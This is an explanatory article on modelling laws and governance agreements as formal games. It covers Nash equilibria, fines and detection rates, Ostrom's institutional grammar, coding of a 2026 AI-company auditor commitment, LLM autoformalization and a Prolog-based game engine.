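# Modelling institutional rules as games to test governance designs before they are adopted

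## What it means to treat an institution as a game

The game-theoretic analysis of institutions is a method for studying laws, treaties, oversight bodies and other systems of rules by writing the rules out as a formal game and working out which behaviour they reward. An institution here means the set of rules, roles and procedures that structure how people or organisations deal with each other. Fishing quotas, auctions and licensing schemes for AI developers are all examples. Ministries and companies are participants in institutions, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, called such bodies "artificial players" to distinguish them from the "rules of the game". Analysts can apply the method to rules already in force, to explain what people do under them, or to a draft, when a bad clause is still easy to remove.

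Hurwicz wanted economic models to treat institutions as variables, where most had treated them as fixed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, met a similar problem in her fieldwork on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, whose rules differed so much from place to place that she needed a common way to describe them. Frey, Hedges and colleagues (2021), in *Composing games into complex institutions*, count both as forerunners of the attempt to model whole institutions as linked games. AI researchers have since become interested in institutions too. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, list them with understanding, communication and commitment as capabilities on which cooperation among people and machines depends.

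### Two firms and a safety test

Suppose two firms are each about to release a product, and each must decide whether to run a safety test first. The firms are the *players*, and testing and skipping the test are their *actions*. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome; here it can stand for profit in millions, though the figures are invented. A firm that skips while its rival tests reaches the market first and earns 9, while the rival earns 2. If both test, each earns 6. If both skip, neither gets a lead, accidents put customers off the product, and each earns 4. In the table, firm A's payoff comes first.

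| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A skips** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

With no rule in place, each firm does better by skipping testing, whether the other firm tests (9 rather than 6) or skips (4 rather than 2). So both skip and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both tested. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. Both firms testing is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 6 to 9 by skipping.

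Now add a rule. An inspector detects a skipped test with probability *q*, and the offending firm then pays a fine *F*. A firm that used to earn *u* by skipping still earns *u* with probability 1 − *q*, but earns *u* − *F* with probability *q*. On average that comes to

(1 − *q*)*u* + *q*(*u* − *F*) = *u* − *qF*.

If the firm would earn *v* by testing, skipping is the worse choice when *u* − *qF* < *v*, which is the same as

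*qF* > *u* − *v*.

Testing is the better choice when the expected fine exceeds the gain from skipping. In the table, that gain is 3 when the rival tests and 2 when the rival skips, so an expected fine above 3 makes testing better in either case. With a fine of 10, the inspector has to catch more than 30% of skipped tests. If the inspector catches only 10%, the fine has to be above 30.

A fine can satisfy the condition on paper and still fail to deter. If a firm has only 12 to lose, a fine of 30 is effectively a fine of 12, which deters very little at a 10% detection rate. If the inspector has probability *e* of wrongly fining a firm that did test, then testing earns *v* − *eF* and the condition tightens to (*q* − *e*)*F* > *u* − *v*. The condition also assumes that a firm treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 as equivalent to a certain loss of 3, which a cautious or desperate firm may not.

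When the expected fine lies between 2 and 3, the stable outcomes are those in which one firm tests and the other skips. If the fine stays at 10 and the inspector catches 25% of skipped tests, the expected fine is 2.5. A firm that skips alone then earns 6.5, still more than the 6 it would get by testing. If both skip, each earns 1.5, and either could get 2 by testing instead. (There is also an equilibrium in which each firm decides by tossing a fair coin.) A fine that is slightly too small can therefore produce one compliant firm and one that profits from the other's compliance, rather than slightly imperfect compliance by both.

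The table doesn't show which firm ends up testing, because it leaves out timing. To include timing, game theorists use an *extensive-form game*, which they draw as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a possible move, and the payoffs are at the tips. Inspection is a chance move with branches of probability *q* and 1 − *q*. The tree also shows *information*, meaning what a player knows when its turn comes. If B cannot see what A did, B has to make the same choice in both cases, and the tree is equivalent to the table. If B can see, it may respond differently to each move. A *strategy* is a plan that gives an action for every point at which the player might have to move, so B has four strategies when it can see A's move: always test, always skip, copy A, or do the opposite of A.

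If A moves first and B sees the move, with the expected fine still at 2.5, the analyst solves the game tree from its end, a procedure called *backward induction*. If A has tested, B earns 6 by testing and 6.5 by skipping, so B skips. If A has skipped, B earns 2 by testing and 1.5 by skipping, so B tests. A can foresee both replies and so expects to earn 2 by testing and 6.5 by skipping. A therefore skips, and B tests.

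The same tree has another Nash equilibrium, in which B plans to skip no matter what A does. A's best reply is to test, which gives A 2 rather than 1.5, and when A tests, B has no reason to change the plan. But the plan depends on a threat that B would regret carrying out, because if A skipped anyway, B would get 1.5 when it could have had 2. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such plans because it must be an equilibrium from every later point of the game as well as from the start. Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria. The distinction matters a good deal for institutions because enforcement depends largely on threats.

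If the inspector catches 40%, the expected fine is 4 and the problem disappears. B gets more by testing, both when A has tested (6 against 5) and when A has not (2 against 0). Since B will test either way, A also tests, and gets 6 instead of 5.

### What a designer can change

Between those versions of the story, the inspection rate changed but the firms' desire for profit did not. Hurwicz formalized this distinction. A *game form*, which economists also call a mechanism, specifies who may do what and when, and what outcome follows. It becomes a game only when the analyst adds the players' payoffs. In Hurwicz's example of an election, the outcome is who wins, and the payoff is how each participant feels about the result. Legislation can change the game form directly, but it can affect payoffs only through the game form.

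Even a fine affects payoffs only by changing the outcome, which leaves the firm with 10 million less. The legislature does not control how much the firm minds that loss. Suppose the owners value beating their rival to market at 5, on top of any profit. When the rival tests, they gain 8 from skipping instead of 3, so the expected fine of 4 that was enough to deter an ordinary firm no longer deters them. Their different preferences create a different game with the same game form, so a designer who has the rules right but the preferences wrong will predict the wrong behaviour.

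*Institutions as Families of Game Forms* (Hurwicz, 1996) defines an institution as a family of game forms. A family is useful because one testing statute may cover a market of two firms and a market of ten, each with its own game tree. *On the Notion of Social Institutions* (Carmona, 2002) compares this definition with a rival one from the economist Andrew Schotter, who defines institutions as the stable patterns of behaviour that develop under the rules. Carmona also defines institutions by the strategies people follow, and argues that this approach does not conflict with Hurwicz's. Hurwicz's definition is more practical for drafting because drafters write the rules and have no direct control over the equilibrium that results.

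Schotter's version is still a useful warning that the rule on paper can differ from the rule in use, which is the one participants follow and enforce. In Ostrom's example of the speed limit, the police tolerate some speeds above the official maximum before they issue a penalty, and drivers adjust to that. An analyst who models the posted limit is therefore modelling a different rule from the one in use.

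The game has to contain the forbidden moves for the same reason. Hurwicz rejected some economists' argument that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because nobody gains by leaving it. The argument considers only departures to other *legal* strategies, and a player may gain by moving to an illegal one. He called the game that includes the illegal options the "true game", and counted enforcement as successful when those options are less attractive than the legal ones. If the two-firm model had left out "skip" because the law forbids it, perfect compliance would have been an assumption, and the model could not have tested whether the firms would comply.

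### Ostrom's list of parts

To model a real institution as a game, an analyst must first decide what to include. Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is a checklist for this. Its unit of analysis is the *action situation*, any setting in which two or more participants choose among actions that jointly produce outcomes. Physical conditions, the attributes of the community, and the rules shape the situation from outside. The situation itself has seven parts, and Ostrom (2011) notes in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* that game theorists use the same elements to construct formal games.

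| Part of the action situation | In the two-firm example | A rule that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Firms A and B | A licence that keeps some firms out |
| Positions | Both are developers | A new post of outside auditor |
| Actions | Test or skip | Permission to buy a test from a laboratory |
| Potential outcomes | Tested or untested products on sale | A maximum failure rate for products |
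| Control over outcomes | Each firm decides on its own release | Release only with the inspector's consent |
| Information | Whether B sees A's choice | A duty to publish test results |
| Costs and benefits | Profits and the fine | A larger fine |

The table also shows that a fine is one of several things a designer can change. Debate about a rule tends to focus on the bottom row, but in the example above, who tested depended on whether B could see A's choice.

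The framework makes no predictions on its own because, in Ostrom's terms, a framework only lists the variables. A theory adds assumptions about how they work, and a model makes those assumptions precise enough to calculate with. Game theory is one of several theories compatible with the framework. Other work builds simulations on the same unit, including *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), which simulates problems such as farmers sharing a limited resource.

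A designer can change rules sooner than the other two sets of outside variables, the physical conditions and the community. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, treat those two as fixed in the short term and human-made rules as open to revision. A regulator cannot quickly make a product easier to test or its makers less competitive, but can raise a fine or order more inspections. But Ostrom points out that outcomes slowly feed back into the outside variables, so a forecast that holds the community fixed becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

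### The what-if question

Montes and colleagues call the resulting exercise *what-if analysis*. The analyst builds a game from the physical conditions, the community and the present rules, and predicts its outcome. The analyst then changes one rule, builds a second game and predicts its outcome using the same assumptions about how players choose. Because everything else is the same, any difference between the two predictions comes from the rule change.

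Ostrom's Snatch Game has two households, one with ten chickens and the other with ten sacks of potatoes. Each values its own goods at 1 a unit and the other's at 2, at least for the first few, so swapping five for five would raise both from 10 to 15. But there are no property rights, so if the first household brings out five chickens to trade, the second can grab them and keep its potatoes. That would leave the first household with 5 and the second with 20. The first household expects this and never makes the offer. Ostrom then introduces elementary property rights and a judge who must return stolen goods and confiscate the thief's own. Snatching now leaves the first household with 10 and the second with 0, so the second household trades, and both get 15.

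The households and their goods are the same throughout, yet the change took seven separate rules, among them who may become a judge, who may report a theft and what the judge must then do. Rules work in combination, so the effect of changing one depends on the rest: a fine of any size does nothing while the chance of detection is zero. Wording counts as well. If the rules merely permitted the judge to punish, Ostrom observes, a thief whose brother was the judge might reckon differently. (Her model leaves out the judge's own motives, a simplification that becomes serious once the enforcer is a regulator with a budget and a career.)

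*Mechanism design*, the field for which Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, works in the opposite direction, starting from a stated goal and deriving rules whose equilibria achieve it. Public goods are a standard case. If people pay for a shared service according to how much they say they value it, each gains by understating that value, so honesty is not a Nash equilibrium. In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard found rules that avoid this problem. In the simplest version, each participant names a number within set limits. With three or more participants, the equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

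For the two firms, a what-if analyst compares detection rates of 25% and 40% and finds that only the higher rate gets both firms to test. A mechanism designer who knows that the fine cannot exceed 10, and that inspections cost money, solves for the cheapest rate that works and gets just over 30%. Solving is clearly better for a problem this small. But Ostrom objects that real institutions combine so many rules that no analyst could examine all the combinations, even with a computer, and so "the option of optimal design is not available to mere mortals". McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, is wary even of the word "design", because it suggests that analysts can give communities unbiased advice. What-if analysis is less ambitious, and its results are more limited. Someone who compares three drafts learns which of them does best, but not whether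 a different draft would do better.

The analyst first writes the rules in a standard form and turns them into a game, then predicts what the players will do and scores the predicted outcome against stated criteria. After that, people or AI agents play the game. If they behave differently from the prediction, the analyst goes back to the rules or to the assumptions about the players.

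## Writing the rules down so that they can be analysed

Drafters leave out what they expect readers to know. For example, "Test results shall be published within thirty days" is an ordinary legal sentence, but it omits who must publish the results. Every move in a game must have a player, so someone must first go through the text sentence by sentence and decide who must do what.

The usual tool for this is the *institutional grammar*, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). They divided each *institutional statement*, a sentence that guides behaviour, into up to five parts, abbreviated ADICO. The right-hand column of the table codes a rule for the two firms: developers must test a product before releasing it, or else pay a fine of 10.

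| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A**ttributes | Whom the statement covers | Developers |
| **D**eontic | Must, must not or may | Must |
| a**I**m | The action or outcome | Test a product |
| **C**onditions | When, where and how | Before release |
| **O**r else | The penalty for not complying | Pay a fine of 10 |

A statement with no attributes covers every member of the group, and one with no conditions holds at all times and in all places.

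Crawford and Ostrom used the parts to distinguish three kinds of statement. "Developers test before release" has only AIC and is a *shared strategy*, which describes what developers do without obliging them to do it. "Developers must test before release" has ADIC and is a *norm*. Adding the fine makes it ADICO, a *rule*. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, and much of what lawyers call rules would count as norms.

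In Crawford and Ostrom's scheme, a norm becomes a rule only if it has an "or else", a sanction that the participants, or a body acting for them, decided on in advance. Other norms or rules must also assign somebody to watch for breaches and somebody to punish them. A firm that skips testing may lose friends in the industry, but that doesn't meet these conditions, so the norm of testing is not yet a rule.

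The classification affects the payoffs. A shared strategy leaves them alone and only tells each player what to expect of the others. For a norm, Crawford and Ostrom added a *delta parameter*, a number for the pride, guilt, esteem or reproach that comes with keeping or breaking it. A rule can have a delta too, along with its penalty. If δ is the total advantage that the norm gives to compliance, the condition for testing to be the better choice becomes

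*qF* + δ > *u* − *v*,

where *qF* is the expected fine and *u* − *v* the gain from skipping. When the gain is 3, a norm without a fine works only if δ is above 3. An expected fine of 2.5, which was slightly too small on its own, is enough once δ exceeds 0.5. The trouble is that δ is very hard to measure, and an analyst who is free to pick its value can make any norm succeed on paper.

### More detail: Institutional Grammar 2.0

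Real statutes do not fit neatly into the five-part scheme. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) revised it in several ways that matter for building games. It gave the receiver of an action its own field, the *Object*. Every regulative statement must have Attributes, an Aim and a Context (the codebook's name for the conditions), although a coder may infer these from the surrounding text. The other fields are optional.

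The revised grammar also splits the Context in two. *Activation conditions* are the circumstances in which a statement applies, and *execution constraints* limit how someone carries out the action. Take the sentence "When a model passes the capability threshold, its developer must test it within thirty days at an outside laboratory." Passing the threshold is an activation condition, so in the game tree it determines whether the developer has a duty to test. The thirty days and the outside laboratory are execution constraints, so they determine which of the developer's moves count as compliance. If a coder mistakenly records the laboratory as an activation condition, a developer that never approaches a laboratory never has to test.

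Another change is *nesting*, in which one statement contains or links to another. "Or else pay a fine" omits who must impose the fine, so the full version is "or else the inspector must fine the developer". This inner statement has its own Attributes, Deontic and Aim, and it may have an "or else" for inspectors who don't impose the fine. To write it out, the coder has to choose between "must" and "may", the distinction behind Ostrom's worry about the thief whose brother is the judge. Conditions can also contain statements. For example, "if the auditor reports a fault" is an event with an actor and an action, so it belongs in the tree as the auditor's move.

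A *constitutive statement*, in Frantz and Siddiki's terms, creates or defines a part of the institution rather than telling someone what to do. An example is "A frontier model is a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power." Such a statement has a different set of fields: the entity it defines (frontier model), the function that links the entity to its properties (is), and the properties themselves (trained with more than the set amount). Definitions deserve as much care as duties, because raising the computing threshold can remove a company from the game even if the duties in the statute don't change.

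Frantz and Siddiki offer three levels of detail for coding rules. IG Core records the basic fields, IG Extended breaks them into finer pieces, and IG Logico adds labels for meaning. The definitions are the same at every level, so a team can code a whole statute at the Core level and do the slower, more detailed coding only for the clauses that the predicted behaviour depends on.

### A commitment with no "or else"

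On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page accord: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the White House statement included a commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026".

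That commitment is short enough to code in full.

| Field | Coding | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Elon Musk signed in September for xAI |
| Deontic | Must | Inferred from "agreed to" |
| Aim | Hire | September wording: "partner with" |
| Object | An external auditor | September wording: "independent", and an evaluator will do |
| Activation conditions | None | |
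| Execution constraints | By 31 December 2026; for the purpose of monitoring model safety | No date for finishing the work |
| Or else | None | |

The Deontic is open to dispute. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI in Free Press Journal, paraphrased the September accord with "must" and "mandates", while Mascellino used "should". A strict coder might even read "agreed to" as a report of what the companies plan to do, which would make the commitment a shared strategy. "Must" seems the better reading because the executives publicly signed a promise and Trump called it morally binding.

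The wording of the Aim and its purpose matters more. In September the outsider's job was to assess whether the companies' "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". In December it was to monitor model safety. An auditor could do the September job by checking that each alarm works and that someone answers it, without forming a view on whether the model is dangerous. A modeller has to decide which job the auditor in the game is doing, or model both.

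No sanction appears in either version. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. The nearest thing to a threat is a passage, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes, to the effect that it may make sense in time to turn the steps into law. But the passage doesn't make legislation depend on a breach, and it gives nobody the task of deciding whether one has occurred. The commitment is therefore a norm. (An "or else" can sit in a different document. A general law against deceiving customers might reach a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned, and a careful coder would look for such laws before leaving the field empty.)

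Alongside the auditor deadline, the companies made a weaker promise that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A company that tried but failed to hold the meeting by then has broken the norm if the Aim is to hold a meeting, but has kept it if the Aim is only to try to hold one.

Even a complete coding leaves a modeller a long way from a game. These are the main gaps:

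- **Who the auditor is.** The pact names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a stake in strict qualifications, but the omission is plain from the wording.
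- **Who pays.** "Hire" suggests that the company does. The fee, the length of the contract and the grounds for ending it are all open.
- **What the auditor sees.** A company could hand over everything or a folder of its own choosing. Desai argues that evaluators must have access to sufficient evidence and freedom to report unfavourable findings.
- **When the work ends.** Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.
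- **What follows a bad report.** Under the September text the board committee receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. There is no time limit for a fix and no duty to hold back a release in the meantime.

These gaps change the prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a narrow audit costs a company 1, a thorough audit costs 4, and the company loses 3 in reputation if it breaks its promise by hiring nobody. It buys the narrow audit. If the reputational loss rises to 10, it still buys the narrow audit, because that keeps the promise as well as the thorough one does. Public pressure to honour the commitment can't improve the audit while the narrow version counts as compliance. The audit could improve if the rules defined "audit" to exclude the narrow version, or if customers' preference for a thorough audit were worth more to the company than the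 extra 3 it costs.

The norm may also add little for a company that would have hired outside evaluators anyway. By 19 September, ten days before the signing, Anthropic had already picked Accenture for outside safety evaluations (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). To estimate the commitment's effect, a modeller has to compare what each company does under it with what the company was already doing.

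### Sorting rules by what they change

The grammar describes how a statement is built. Ostrom's seven *rule types* classify statements by the part of the action situation they alter, and she linked each type to a basic verb that a coder can look for in the Aim. The table applies the types to the whole accord. It uses "rule" in the broad sense, since none of its entries has a sanction.

| Type | Basic verb | In the accord | Left open |
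|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Be | Auditor, internal team, board committee | The auditor's term |
| Boundary | Enter or leave | The auditor is external and independent | Qualifications, dismissal |
| Choice | Do | The company hires; the auditor assesses | Whether the auditor may run its own tests |
| Scope | Occur | Models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | How many failures are too many |
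| Aggregation | Jointly affect | The committee oversees fixes | Whether anyone can block a release |
| Information | Send or receive | The committee receives reports | Publication, notice to government |
| Payoff | Pay or receive | Nothing | Fees, penalties, rewards |

Some sentences belong in more than one row. The commitment to hire an external auditor is a choice rule for the company, but it also presupposes a position for the auditor to fill, and "external" is a boundary rule on who may fill it. A coder who gives each sentence a single type will miss some of these rules, so it is safer to split the sentence into its separate rules first.

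A game can't run until every empty cell is filled, and Ostrom specified defaults for missing rules. With no boundary rule, anyone can hold the position. With no choice rule, participants can do whatever is physically possible, and with no aggregation rule, each acts alone. Under these defaults, a company that receives an alarming report can still release its model. A modeller who has good reason to assume something else, such as a cautious board, should record that as an assumption about the board and keep it separate from the coded text.

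### Finding the rule in use

All of this coding starts from the written rules, which sometimes differ from the working rules. Ostrom regarded the working rules as those that participants would cite if fellow participants asked them to explain and justify what they did. With the speed limit, for example, the two differ by a margin that drivers all know.

The obvious way to find out how inspectors apply a rule is to interview them, but the wording of the questions matters. An inspector asked "Do you fine every breach?" will probably repeat the manual, while one asked "What happened the last time you found a breach?" will describe a case. A few dozen such accounts can show, for example, that first offenders get a phone call and only repeat offenders are fined. The analyst then codes that practice with its own fields, with a second offence as the activation condition and a Deontic for the inspector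 that is closer to "may" than "must". Observation helps where people would rather not describe what they do, or no longer notice it, but it is slow, and inspectors may behave better when a researcher is present.

Enforcement records can be used to estimate the chance of a fine, but they are easy to misread because they cover only the breaches that inspectors detected. Suppose an agency's files contain 50 breaches and 45 fines, so that a fine looks 90% certain. If a random survey suggests that there were 500 breaches, a firm that broke the rule had only a 9% chance of paying. With a fine of 10, the expected fine is then 0.9 and not 9. If a firm gains 3 by skipping the test, a model that uses the 90% figure predicts full compliance, while one that uses the 9% figure predicts wholesale evasion.

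Chakraborti and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, compared written rules with practice on a larger scale. They used software to match the written policies of the Apache Software Foundation's incubator, which supports new open-source projects, with the mailing lists of 208 projects. The projects followed the formal requirements, but their daily discussions of governance focused on different topics from those with the most written policy. A modeller working from the policies alone would have got the rules broadly right but missed much of what the participants spent their time deciding.

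There is little evidence yet of how the auditor commitment works in practice. Once the contracts exist, the useful evidence will be their scope, the auditors' access to models, and what happens to the first auditor who reports unfavourable findings.

### Do two coders agree?

Coding involves judgement, so researchers have two people code the same text independently and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of statements on which they agree, but two coders will agree fairly often by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

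κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each coder had kept to the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Take 100 statements and the question of whether each has an "or else". Both coders find one in 10 statements and both find none in 80. In the other 10 they disagree, five each way. They agree on 90%, which sounds excellent. But each coder answered "yes" 15% of the time, so chance alone would give 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and

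κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

At least one coder saw a sanction in 20 statements, but the coders agreed on only half of those. A single agreement figure for all fields would hide this disagreement, because coders agree easily on Attributes and Aims that the text states outright. For building a game, agreement on sanctions and activation conditions matters more than the average. High agreement also does not prove that the coding is right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

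### Coding by machine

Hand coding is slow, and researchers have been automating it. NLP4Gov, a software library that Chakraborti and other colleagues released in 2024, converts policy texts into symbolic representations of who must do what. Language models can go further and write the game itself. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) gave GPT-4o prose descriptions of strategic situations, with one worked example, and had it write a logic program for each. A solver checked the syntax and returned any errors for the model to correct. The final programs were syntactically correct in 98% of cases, but only 88% represented the right game.

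*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*, by the same researchers, reports a wider gap between correct syntax and correct substance. It covered 110 descriptions of five games, each with two players and two actions. All of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs were syntactically correct and 76.5% were right in substance, compared with 99.8% and 77% for GPT-4o. Both models are now far behind the best, so these percentages are a poor guide to current performance. The gap still matters because a solver will reject a program with a missing bracket but will compute the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the wrong way round.

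Prose also tends to leave implicit what each player knows at each move. "Each firm decides whether to test" could describe firms that can watch each other or firms that can't, and in the two-firm example that difference determined who tested. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, found that a language model wrote better game trees when it first identified what each player knows and only then wrote the tree.

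These experiments used descriptions that people had written to convey a game. A statute or an accord is harder to formalise because it leaves many fields blank, and a model may fill them with what similar texts usually contain. Given the auditor commitment, it could carry over "independent" from the September wording or add a penalty because most audit rules have one. One safeguard is to have the model quote the exact words that support each field and mark everything else as inferred. Human coders can then check a sample field by field, using kappa to measure agreement.

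Where the codings still differ, the analyst can build both games. Suppose inspectors "may" fine in one coding and "must" in the other. If the firms test in both games, the disagreement can be left unresolved. If they test in only one, the drafters should settle the wording before anyone relies on the prediction.

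## Generating a game from the written rules

Once the rules are coded, an analyst can draw the game tree by hand, but one new clause may mean redrawing the whole tree. Montes and colleagues automated this step. Their *Action Situation Language* (ASL) is a notation for describing action situations, and it runs on Prolog. In Prolog, the user writes facts and if-then statements, and the computer derives what follows from them. A *game engine* then turns the ASL description into an extensive-form game.

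### The three files

An ASL description has three files, one for each set of outside variables in Ostrom's framework. The agents file lists everyone who might take part, with any relevant attributes, such as a firm's size. The states file covers the physical conditions, the facts that hold at the start, the conditions that end the game, and the facts that can't be true together (a fisher can't be in two places at once). The rules file is usually the only one that changes in a what-if analysis.

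Every rule has four parts: a label for its action situation, a type, a priority number, and a statement of the form "if … then … where …". Two rules for the firms that must decide whether to run a safety test might look like this:

```
rule(testing, choice, 0,
  if role(F,developer) then can(F,skip) where []).

rule(testing, choice, 1,
  if role(F,developer) then ~can(F,skip) where [frontier(F)]).
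```

*F* stands for any firm. The priority-0 rule lets every developer skip the test. The priority-1 rule uses the sign ~ to withdraw that option from developers of frontier models. The square brackets after "where" hold any further conditions, so the activation conditions of the institutional grammar would naturally go there.

ASL has four types of rule.

| Type | What it determines | In the two-firm example |
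|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who takes part | Both firms |
| Position | Who has which role | Both are developers |
| Choice | What each role can do, given the facts | Developers can test or skip |
| Control | What follows from the moves, and how probably | If both test, each earns 6 |

Ostrom had seven types. In ASL, control rules do the work of her scope, aggregation and payoff rules, and information rules have no equivalent.

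Default rules, which describe the situation before any regulation, have priority 0, and regulations have higher priorities. To settle conflicts, the engine sorts the applicable choice rules from highest to lowest priority and accepts each consequence unless it contradicts one already accepted. For a frontier developer, the engine accepts "cannot skip" first and then rejects "can skip".

The analyst also sets a threshold, and the engine ignores every rule with a priority above it. The same files produce the game without the ban at a threshold of 0 and with the ban at a threshold of 1. This is convenient when each draft adds to the one before. Rival drafts are harder to handle, because a draft at priority 2 inherits every rule at priority 1 that it doesn't explicitly cancel.

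If two contradictory rules have the same priority, the result can depend on their order in the file. Lawyers have conventions for such conflicts, for example that a specific provision prevails over a general one. The engine uses only the priority numbers, so the modeller must resolve the conflict first and set the priorities to match.

### From the files to a tree

The engine builds the tree one round at a time:

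1. It applies the boundary and position rules to find the players and their roles. The starting facts become the root of the tree.
2. It applies the choice rules to find what each player can do now, and adds a layer of branches for each player. Within a round, nobody sees what the others choose.
3. For every combination of moves, it applies the control rules to find the new facts. Where more than one result is possible, it adds a chance move.
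4. It makes each resulting position the root of a new round, and continues until the game meets an ending condition or reaches the analyst's limit on rounds.

A control rule specifies only what changes. The engine carries every other fact forward, unless the states file declares it incompatible with a new fact. If the modeller forgets to declare that a fisher can be in only one place, a fisher who sails from one spot to another will be at both spots.

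When several control rules involve chance, the engine multiplies their probabilities. Suppose both firms skip the test and each has a 40% chance of being caught. The chance move then has four branches: both pay the fine (16%), only A pays (24%), only B pays (24%), or neither does (36%). This is right if the inspector chooses the firms independently. If the inspector visits either both firms or neither, the modeller has to write a joint rule with two branches: both pay (40%) or neither does (60%). The average fine is the same, but the chance that both firms pay rises from 16% to 40%.

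The engine attaches the facts to each end of the tree but doesn't assign payoffs. The analyst specifies how much each player values those facts, so the engine's output is close to what Hurwicz called a game form.

The software solves the game by applying backward induction to whole rounds. It turns each round into a payoff table, finds a Nash equilibrium, and replaces the round with the payoffs the players expect from it. If each step finds a true equilibrium, the result is subgame-perfect. The textbook chapter *Games with Sequential Actions* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) explains that when players take turns and see every earlier move, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody acts at random. ASL's simultaneous rounds have no such guarantee, and some of the solutions below involve random choices.

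AI4Europe's public *ngames* library builds the whole tree from the three files with one command. Users can set the threshold and the maximum number of rounds.

### Two ways to write a ban

"Developers must not skip the test" can become two quite different pieces of code. *Regimentation* makes the forbidden act impossible. In ASL this is a choice rule that removes the action, like the priority-1 rule above. *Sanctioning* leaves the act possible and punishes it with some probability *P*. That takes a control rule, here with *P* = 0.4:

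```
rule(testing, control, 1,
  if does(F,skip)
  then [fined(F) withProb 0.4, unfined(F) withProb 0.6]
  where []).
```

A modeller can treat an obligation as a prohibition, because a duty to test amounts to a ban on every other action. The modeller can then remove those other actions from the game or attach a penalty to them.

In the two-firm game, both versions of the ban lead both firms to test if the fine is 10 and the firms care only about profit. If the owners also value beating their rival at 5, the expected fine of 4 is too small to make the sanctioned ban work, but both firms still test under the regimented ban because they have no other option. Regimentation is a fair description of an online shop whose software blocks listings of untested products, but a poor description of a statute, which firms can break, because it leaves out the illegal moves that Hurwicz wanted in the game.

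Sanctions are easier to get wrong. In the template that Montes and colleagues give, the punishment replaces the ordinary results of the action, so a modeller who writes "lose 10" as the punishment accidentally changes the law. A firm that skips alone and gets caught should end up with 9 − 10 = −1, but in this version it also loses its earnings and ends up with −10. On average it earns 9 − 19*P*, so testing looks better once *P* exceeds 3/19, or about 16%, when the correct threshold is 30%. The code would run without errors, but the resulting inspection rate would be about half of what is needed. The modeller can avoid this by recording the fine as a separate fact, as above, and subtracting it when assigning payoffs.

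In this code, chance determines detection and punishment. ASL can also model the enforcer as a player who may decline to punish, as Montes and colleagues do in their version of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's norms game.

### A limit on repeated defection

Montes and colleagues first tried the system on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game with the same structure as the two-firm example. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. Both get 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. Under the default rules, both players defect in all three rounds and each finishes with a total of 9.

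A further regulation barred any player from defecting three times in a row. This short regulation took three ASL rules and two entries in the states file, because the game had to count each player's consecutive defections. Under the new regulation, the players cooperate some of the time, and each finishes with 12.

The payoffs explain the figure. Whatever the other player does, defecting adds 3 to a player's own score and takes 6 from the other's. Each player therefore defects as often as the rule allows, which is twice in three rounds. Two defections bring in 6, and the other player's one act of cooperation brings in another 6. The ban has not made cooperation attractive. It forces one cooperative move from each player, and the players don't care which round it falls in. (In the published solution, they toss a coin in the opening round.)

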